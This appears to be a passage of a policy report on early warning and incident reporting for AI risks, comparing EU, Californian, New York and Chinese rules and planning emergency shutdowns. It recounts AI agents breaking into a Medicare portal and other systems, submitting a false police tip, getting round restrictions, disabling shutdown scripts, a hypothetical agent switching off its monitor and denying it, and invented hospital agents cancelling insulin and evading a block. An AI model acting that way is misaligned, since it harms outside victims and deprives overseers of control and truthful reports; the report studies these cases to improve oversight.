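Applications can cause false alarms. A company that wants to build one 200-megawatt centre may apply in four regions and take the best offer, so four operators plan for 800 megawatts between them. With a yellow line at 300 megawatts, two such applications in a region would set off the alarm even if neither centre is built there. The IEA notes that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and expects that some will never go ahead. Operators could require a deposit that the company loses if it withdraws, which would deter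 most speculative applications.

AI's effect on electricity demand is easier to separate from other causes than its effect on jobs. A large data centre usually has its own meter, so the grid operator knows how much electricity it uses. The meter doesn't show how much of that goes to training models rather than, say, streaming films, and only the centre's owner could supply that breakdown. The operator doesn't need it to prevent outages, because too much demand will overload a cable whatever the electricity is used for.

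### Public opinion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball, and people noticed. A company that wanted to change its users' opinions would presumably be more discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether discreet persuasion by AI changes people's opinions.

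Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

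Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot could persuade people, but its conversations seldom turned to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it, although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. In a separate trial, they paid people to discuss social media, and a chatbot with similar instructions moved opinion about five times as far as the covert one, measured in standard deviations.

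The 1-point result has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect on this question from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which only just passed the researchers' test for significance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. But the experiment covered only one policy for eight weeks, and people may have stronger or weaker opinions about other policies.

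A shift of 1 point could still decide a close vote. If 10 million voters all used such a chatbot, 100,000 of them would change sides. To see whether a survey would notice, suppose that half the public supports a policy and a pollster compares two groups of equal size. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the share in favour and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.01, this comes to 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group.

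An ordinary poll surveys about 1,000 people. Two polls of that size would detect a 1-point change about 7 per cent of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent when nothing has changed. They can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more. To detect the 21-point effect of an open conversation, 90 people in each group would be enough.

Even 78,000 interviews wouldn't identify the cause of a shift in opinion, because views on basic income also change with unemployment, election campaigns and recent television coverage. Velez and colleagues could attribute the shift to the chatbot because they randomly assigned people to it, which a pollster can't do with a commercial product.

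Testing the chatbot would be much cheaper. In the experiment, covert users assigned arguments in favour of basic income had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned arguments against had 1.8. At ten conversations a week, that is about 2 to 4 of every 100 conversations. A tester who held 1,000 ordinary conversations with the chatbot could therefore expect 20 to 40 mentions, and could compare that number with the results from another company's chatbot or last month's version. Holding more conversations about the economy would produce more mentions. However, the tester has to guess which subject the chatbot is promoting a view on, and a company that recognised the tester's accounts could give them a version that doesn't promote a view.

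### Which effects give early warning

| Effect | Earliest useful indicator | When it arrives | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded power grid | Applications for connection | Often years before the load | Companies applying in several places |
| Too few programmers | Enrolment in computing courses | About four years before the missing graduates | Students retraining later could fill the gap |
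| Fewer junior jobs | Vacancies for beginners | Weeks or months after firms cut back | Interest rates, recession, earlier overhiring |
| Chatbot that covertly pushes a view | Regular test conversations | Possibly within days of the change | Ordinary variation in a model's answers |
| Small shift in public opinion | Very large surveys | After the shift, if at all | News and political campaigns |

Early warning is easiest where people have to commit themselves before the effect occurs, as a company does when it applies for power or a student does when choosing a degree. Hiring is harder to track because a firm that decides not to hire anyone this year doesn't have to report it. A labour ministry can detect a fall in hiring sooner by collecting vacancy data every week, but the first school leavers affected will already have had their applications ignored, and the argument over how much of the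 fall was due to AI will probably last for years. Changes in public opinion are even harder to detect, because a small shift may leave no measurable trace, so the only practical early warning is to monitor the chatbots.

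## Reporting a warning in time

The person who first notices a danger often can't stop it alone. In the example of the poisoned model, the developer had a correction in March, but only the firms that supplied the councils could install it. A warning can come too late because of a delay in detecting, which is the time between an event and its discovery, or a delay in telling, which is the time between the discovery and a report to someone who can act. Most laws limit only the delay in telling, though in the best-documented cases of 2026 the companies took longer to notice what their agents had done than to report it.

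### What a reporting rule has to settle

A developer can search its own logs, while the owner of a damaged system may not realise that an AI was responsible. But the owner knows what the system contained and may notice the damage first. A good rule would therefore require both to report. European and American AI laws put this duty on the developer, and China's cybersecurity rules put it on whoever runs the affected network.

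The definition of a reportable event determines how many reports an office receives. If only deaths count, the office will receive very few reports, each after someone has died, but if every odd action by an agent counts, it will receive more than anyone has time to read. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of the company's records for break-ins by its Claude models flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second scan of those found only four serious incidents.

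Near misses are harder to define than accidents, but they give more warning. Aviation has a useful precedent in NASA's confidential reporting system, which has taken near-miss reports from American pilots since 1976 and removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the pilot reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Without that protection, a pilot who had nearly hit another aircraft with no witnesses would have a good reason to keep quiet.

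A short deadline also makes a report less accurate, because the company has less time to investigate. The usual solution is to ask for a brief first notice and a fuller account later. The recipient matters as much as the deadline, since a report that arrives within an hour is of little use if nobody reads it until the next day.

### The rules in force

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most finely graded deadlines. A developer that has signed it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the European Commission's AI Office within two days. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as the law firm BCLP notes. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes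 aware of its model's involvement. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), reasonable suspicion is enough, so a company can't wait for proof before reporting.

The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. But Article 55 of the AI Act makes the underlying duty mandatory by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on a separate rule for high-risk systems.

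California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute counts the 15 days from discovery, as does the law firm DWT (2025), but an analysis for the California Assembly counts them from the incident. The difference is large when a company is slow to notice. If an agent does something reportable on 18 July and its developer finds out two months later, a deadline counted from the incident would fall on 2 August, about seven weeks before the developer learns of the incident.

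SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the California Assembly's analysis gives a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Of the provisions in the four sets of rules, this is the closest to a duty to report a near miss, but DWT's summary of the definition omits it.

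New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but cuts the deadline to 72 hours.

China has no separate deadline for reporting AI incidents. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover an AI incident if it damages networks, systems or data and reaches a set level of severity. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the fines for breaches of network security. Its new article on AI calls for better risk monitoring but does not specify who must report what.

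| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Classes of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed | Serious harm that a model caused or probably caused | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office | Inherent and application |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another safety authority | Inherent and application |
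| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Inherent and application |
| China, incident measures | Operator of the affected network | Damage to networks, systems or data above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for others | The sector's regulator and police, or the CAC's provincial office | Inherent and application, if a network suffers |

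None of the four covers secondary risks. The EU code comes closest because it mentions fundamental rights and the environment, but a developer still has to link the harm to its own model. Nobody could do that for a gradual loss of junior jobs. Employment law offers a partial substitute. New York asks employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation contributed, but this record has the same weaknesses as other counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

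The four deadlines don't cover near misses like the poisoned model. When the researcher found the hidden string in March, nobody had lost any money, so none of the deadlines would have started. Another Chinese rule might have helped. Since 2021, makers of network products have had two days to report security vulnerabilities to the industry ministry, though it is unclear whether model weights count as a network product.

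The rules differ more on whether a report can be used against the company that makes it. According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. China's measures go further and allow a lighter penalty, or none, for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. California's SB 53, in the text published by Sidley, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. This spares the company some embarrassment but also prevents researchers from learning from the reports.

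### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model it never meant to release. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The answer should have been in published statistics. When the model couldn't get it, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave to parliament.

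- **19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.:** The agent breaks in. It is still 18 June in the United States, which is why some accounts give that date.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models have broken into Hugging Face, and reviews its earlier training and tests for other victims.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare break-in.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
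- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw that the agent used, and notify Australia's signals intelligence agency.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in.
- **22 September:** Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
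- **23 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses the break-in at the United Nations in New York.
- **28 September:** OpenAI apologises.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the break-in and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The slow detection is partly understandable, since the company was searching billions of runs, but it began the search only after the Hugging Face case. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

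The 29 days are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Albanese complained that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said that Altman did not mention the matter.

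Despite the wait, the report was also inaccurate. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's public statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. For the eighteen days until that statement, the agency had less reason to change its passwords than it should have had. In both the email and the statement, OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patients' records.

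The statement also covers three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents had used in unexpected ways. At the Victorian health department, for example, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI was unsure how much of the system's information was meant to be accessible. An operator with this doubt should probably report the access anyway, because the key's owner can quickly resolve it.

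The Australian government added delays of its own. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not read it for almost 36 hours, although the agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock. OpenAI had described the break-in as a "security vulnerability", so staff began by checking whether the flaw existed. If the subject line had mentioned that an AI agent had broken in on 19 June, the email might have reached a minister sooner. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened and nine days after the email.

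On the known facts, no rule in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody was killed or injured, so the case falls outside California's definition unless the agent also deceived its developer. New York's law is not yet in force. China's measures would have required the portal's operator to report the incident, within two hours if the operator was a central government body. The EU code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious breaches, but the model was not on sale and the victim was not European. Even if the case had been reportable, California and the EU would have required OpenAI to tell only their own officials, not the organisation its agent broke into.

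Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a committee of the Australian parliament in early October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). His government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

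### The Philadelphia tip

The false tip to the Philadelphia police began with a less demanding task, in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders.

- **18 July:** Claude fills in the form about a real murder, writing "I may have information regarding this case", as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports.
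- **After 18 September:** Anthropic discovers the tip, more than two months after Claude sent it.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police.
- **9 October:** Anthropic publishes a report on this and similar cases.

The police waited 81 days for Anthropic to tell them about the problem, though people have described the delay as two months. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If that is right, the company took at least 62 days to detect the problem and at most 19 more to tell the police.

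The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned this only when they searched their records after Anthropic called. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the police referred to "real victims, grieving families" and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. A detective who had received the tip could have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

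Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal better than this case, because nothing was blocking Claude on the police site. Claude made up a task that nobody should carry out as an exercise, and then carried it out. Training models only to stop at obstacles might not prevent another false tip.

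### What the companies disclosed in the autumn

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models. On 30 July, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and gained access to an outside organisation's systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment.

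The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests models, and disclosed it on 9 September. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and might have stayed unnoticed if no outsider had asked for the records.

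*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), a report dated 9 October, describes four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't work out how long each agency waited to be notified.

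OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models in September, according to Fortune.

An agent can also do something alarming inside the company, with no outside victim to notify. Suppose a developer tells an agent to speed up a server, and the agent takes this as permission to switch off a safety monitor that was slowing the server down. When an engineer asks about the monitor, the agent denies switching it off.

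The false denial would bring such a case close to California's fourth kind of incident, because the model would have misled its developer about monitoring while doing ordinary work. The law would require a report only if the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer would be the first to judge that. A developer that can't explain what its agent did would struggle to rule the risk out, so it would be safer for the law to require a report whenever an agent weakens its own monitoring and lies about it.

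### Why a shorter deadline is not enough

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or agency told | Delay in detecting | Delay in telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | After 18 September | 7 October | At least 62 days | At most 19 days |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By 9 September | At least 6 months | Less than 6 weeks |

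If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. In Philadelphia, a 72-hour limit could have saved at most 16 of the 81 days.

A clock that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look. If two developers have identical agents, and one checks its logs every night while the other checks once a year, the careful one will have far more to report. It may also look worse in the newspapers. The law can correct this by requiring regular checks as well as prompt reports. The longest possible delay is then

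longest delay = time between checks + time to review the results + reporting deadline

With weekly checks, two days of review and a 72-hour deadline, nobody would wait more than 12 days. The formula assumes each check finds everything, but Anthropic's first search shows this is optimistic. Keeping the logs for at least a year would allow a second, better search.

A company with billions of runs every week doesn't need to read them all, because software can pick out the ones to review. An agent that is supposed to work offline should have no contact with outside addresses, so software can flag any such contact within seconds. In Anthropic's large search, the first stage looked for these signs and left about 2 per cent of the transcripts for the second. The check is harder for agents allowed to browse the web, such as the one that found the Medicare portal, because nearly every run will contain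 outside addresses. For these agents, the software has to look for narrower signs, such as commands sent to somebody else's server.

### Employees who know first

Between 12 August and 10 September, some people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in, but the Australian government didn't. One of those employees could in principle have warned the government directly, at the risk of losing their job.

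SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must offer a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The protection covers staff whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee in August would probably have gained little from either law, because the break-in didn't threaten 50 lives, it isn't clear that OpenAI was breaking any California law by staying silent, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients of reports.

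European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office has also run a confidential online channel for such reports since November 2025. But here too the informant needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody is breaking a rule. In China, anyone may report conduct that endangers network security, and the authorities must keep the informant's identity confidential, though this may not reassure an employee whose report would embarrass a company that the state favours.

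SB 53 also provides ways to report risks that don't depend on an employee coming forward. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months. Members of the public can report incidents too. A developer's incident report must state whether internal use was involved, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack. This information is useful because outsiders can almost never see what a model does before its release. But if an agent began misbehaving the day after one assessment, the next wouldn't be due for almost three months.

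### Sharing between companies and countries

One company's report can help another detect a problem sooner. Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts in July if OpenAI hadn't published its account, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to search theirs. Through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, the main American developers also agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in confidence. Confidential sharing can be faster and more detailed, since a company can describe a flaw without teaching criminals to use it. But it leaves out smaller developers and the owners of attacked systems.

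Sharing between governments is less developed. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report to the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a common format for AI incident reports, and the European Commission aims to align its rules with that format. A common format makes it easier to count incidents across countries, but it would not have helped OpenAI's email reach the right office in Canberra.

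Nuclear safety has a better model. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others at once of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. Each country names a contact point that must always be available. An agreement on AI agents could copy this fairly cheaply by having each government publish one address that is staffed day and night. The developer would send a first notice to that address and to the affected organisation on the same day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents.

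### The European Commission's planned investigations

The first test of the EU's rules concerns the break-ins of July. On 14 October the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

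By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, though Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission might open one in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The officials want to know, among other things, whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU. A company that has broken the AI Act's rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

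The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of the exemption gives the Commission some further support, because it covers testing before a model goes on the market but not testing "in real world conditions". The agent inside Hugging Face's servers was in the real world, though the developers had not meant to test it there. The exemption would be harder to claim for the Philadelphia tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months when it filled in the form.

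The outcome will affect how much companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their break-ins, which helped prompt the Commission's questions. If a fine follows, a third developer with a similar incident in its logs may decide not to disclose it. The Commission could reduce that risk by lowering fines for developers that disclose incidents promptly and raising them for those that conceal them.

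## Responding to an emergency

Services Australia staff took eleven days after opening OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal to ask the company for details. People respond faster if somebody has already decided what counts as an emergency, who takes charge and what that person may switch off. TC260 tried to answer these questions for generative AI in an emergency response guide, which it adopted on 15 September 2025, the day it published version 2.0 of the Framework.

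### TC260's emergency guide

The guide is advice for companies that provide generative AI services and for the departments that handle incidents. Zhang and colleagues note that TC260 took its ten incident categories from an existing cybersecurity standard, GB/T 20986-2023: malicious programs, network attacks, data security, harmful content, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and everything else. A leak of patients' records is a data security incident. An invented dose is harder to classify because a standard for computer networks has no category for wrong answers, and a gradual loss of junior jobs does not fit any of the categories.

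Each incident also gets one of four severity levels. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, translates the levels in the 2024 draft as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. The level depends on how important the affected service and data are, how much business is lost and how much harm society suffers. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives a similar account. Other Chinese plans, including the industry ministry's trial plan for data security incidents, use the same scale.

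Providers should report incidents of "level 3 and above" immediately. Since level 1 is the most serious in Chinese practice, this presumably means everything except general incidents. An employee could easily take it to mean level 3 and higher numbers, so a company's own plan should use the names of the levels instead of the numbers.

Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists the guide's four phases as preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review and improvement. These differ slightly from the phases in China's Emergency Response Law, which ends with recovery and reconstruction, because TC260 includes recovery in the handling phase. That makes sense for software, since a provider can often restore a service within hours but may need weeks to find out why it failed.

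Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guide sets out what a provider should do in each phase:

- **Preparation:** Write a plan with separate measures for each category and level of incident. Appoint a response team, train it and hold drills. Secure the systems, compile known risks and lists of keywords, and arrange outside help.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** Decide what to watch, analyse the data and set up automatic alerts.
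- **Handling:** Assess the incident, start the plan, investigate, repair the fault, and test the service before restoring it.
- **Review and improvement:** Evaluate the response, run simulated incidents and record the lessons.

The keyword lists suit a chatbot that might produce banned content. They would do little against an agent that misuses a password, because the harm comes from its actions and its text may look harmless. *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) reports that the draft allowed for suspending a service or adjusting the system in the handling phase.

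The guide deals with one company's incident. China's National Emergency Response Plan covers emergencies that a company can't handle alone. The February 2025 version lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues, who define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, take this as a sign that the authorities are considering catastrophes. They also think much of the technical work remains to be done.

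In an AI emergency, the government's commanders would depend on the developer, which has the logs, the controls and most of the people who understand the system, and which may have caused the problem. After an earthquake, by contrast, officials can send soldiers to a collapsed town without asking anyone's permission.

### From restricting a feature to halting training

A provider can do a lot before it shuts everything down. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared, and an unprepared one could take days to complete any of the steps.

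| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to users | Who would normally order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | Minutes to an hour | One function disappears | Duty engineer or product manager |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Heavy for the people suspended, some of them innocent | Reviewer in the misuse team |
| Withdraw an agent's permissions | Seconds to minutes, if one system controls them | Unfinished tasks, which staff complete by hand | Head of IT at the firm running the agent, or the provider |
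| Return to an earlier model version | An hour or more, if the provider kept it ready | New abilities vanish, and products that rely on them may break | Head of engineering |
| Halt the service | Minutes | Everything that depends on the service stops | Incident lead, then the chief executive; possibly a regulator |
| Halt training | Minutes, after saving a checkpoint | None at first; later models arrive late | Head of research or chief executive |

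In February 2024, Google used the mildest of these responses when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people after a problem with their content. The rest of Gemini kept working. Halting training is at the other end of the table, yet it doesn't affect current users. It leaves the company with idle computers and a later release, which may be why developers find it harder than its place in the table suggests.

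Returning to an earlier version of a model helps only if the fault was introduced after that version. It helps less with agents than with chatbots, because agents keep notes, and the restored model may follow bad notes that the newer one wrote.

Who may order a halt matters as much as how fast the halt works. Suppose a suspected fault would cost customers £1,000 a minute, halting the service costs them £300 a minute, and a director needs 40 minutes to wake up, understand the problem and approve a halt. If the duty engineer halts the service at once, customers lose £12,000 over the 40 minutes, whether or not the fault is real. If the engineer waits, customers lose £40,000 if the fault is real and nothing if it is not. Halting at once is cheaper on average whenever the fault has more than a 30 per cent chance of being real.

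This threshold is C ÷ L, the cost of acting divided by the loss from not acting. The earlier rule for alarm levels used C ÷ (C + L) because it included the cost of acting only when the alarm was false. Customers lose the service during a halt even when the alarm is true, so this threshold is a little higher.

A sensible emergency plan authorizes junior staff to take any step that can be reversed the next morning. The step lasts for a limited number of hours, and only the director can extend it. A company that punishes an engineer for a false alarm in effect withdraws this authority, even if the plan still grants it.

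### Circuit breakers and human control

An electrical circuit breaker automatically cuts the current when it exceeds a fixed limit. A circuit breaker for AI is a rule outside the model that stops it in the same way, for instance when an agent makes more than 20 payments in a minute. It is one way to implement the call for human control in Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0, which doesn't specify the limit or who may reset the breaker.

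TC260 reports that some models have disabled their own shutdown scripts, so a breaker should run under a separate account and, if possible, on separate hardware. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) proposes a physical device, independent of the algorithm, that would cut off a critical system much as a protective relay does in a power grid. This would suit a factory robot better than a chatbot spread over several data centres, where the computers probably run other companies' services too.

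After more than twenty members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI about its agents' break-ins, the company told lawmakers it was developing its own automatic shutdown, according to 虎嗅网's *欢迎来到AGI时代，但关机键在哪里？* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Reuters report. OpenAI didn't explain in detail what behaviour would trigger the shutdown, how it would work or who would decide. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the shutdown would have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal.

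In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, described in 虎嗅网's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most capable systems to keep the ability to slow them, pause access to them and shut them down completely. After consulting other departments, the secretary of homeland security could order such steps if AI caused at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in losses, or tried to bypass its shutdown mechanism.

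As with the reporting rules, triggers based on deaths or losses come too late for early warning. An attempt to evade shutdown can happen before any harm, but someone at the company has to notice it and tell the secretary. The article also raises the problem of who should hold the power to halt a system. A company may delay because a halt costs it money, a government may use the switch against a firm it dislikes, and a second AI supervising the first may share its blind spots.

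Stopping a model prevents new instructions, and closing access keeps users out, but neither recalls instructions an agent has already sent, such as a payment order waiting in a bank's computer. The article therefore favours fixed limits where the action takes place, such as a maximum payment, a delay before an irreversible step, or a separate check of the recipient. The bank can then block a payment because it is too large, without having to decide whether the AI is out of control.

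Human approval can fail too. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao et al., 2026), a July 2026 report from Fudan University, argues that humans should keep the final power to intervene in extreme cases. It also warns that people nominally in charge of military systems often do little more than approve what the machine proposes. The same can happen in an office. A clerk who has to review 400 of an agent's requests in an hour has nine seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

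### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a Chinese provider runs an agent that orders supplies for 400 hospitals. The agent can place, change and cancel orders within each hospital's monthly budget. At 6 p.m. on the last Monday of the month, when many hospitals have little money left, the provider switches the agent to a new version of its model.

- **Monday, 7.40 p.m.:** The agent at one hospital can't afford surgical gloves, so it cancels an insulin order to free the money. Agents at other hospitals start doing the same. No alarm goes off.
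- **Tuesday, 2.10 a.m.:** Three agents have now asked for access to budgets they have never used before. This reaches the alarm level and sends an automatic alert to the duty engineer.
- **2.16:** The engineer opens the alert, reads the logs and finds the cancellations.
- **2.29:** The engineer has to decide whether to act alone, and withdraws every agent's permission to cancel orders. The company's plan allows this without approval. The agents have cancelled 212 orders.
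- **2.40:** The incident lead takes charge and grades the incident as moderate, because patients could go without medicine. The company's reporting officer notifies the regulator at 2.55.
- **3.10:** The engineer notices that the agents have found another way to free money. They leave the orders in place but change the quantity to zero, and have done so 14 times.
- **3.15:** The incident lead has to choose between blocking this method as well and halting the service, and halts it. The plan lets the lead do so for up to twelve hours. Every hospital gets a message to order by telephone.
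- **3.25:** The halt hasn't brought back any insulin, so the customer liaison officer phones the wholesaler, whose lorries leave at 5. The wholesaler's night staff restore 201 of the 226 orders in time.
- **7.30:** Pharmacists borrow insulin from nearby hospitals to cover the 25 missing orders.
- **9.00:** Engineers try the previous version of the model in an isolated copy of the system. It cancels medicines in 6 of 20 trials, because the new version had saved the trick in the agents' memory. They restore the memory from Monday afternoon and repeat the test, first 20 times and then 300, without a single cancellation.
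- **2 p.m.:** The chief executive has to decide whether to restart, and approves the earlier version and the earlier memory for 20 hospitals. The other 380 follow at 6 p.m.
- **The following Monday:** The company holds its review.

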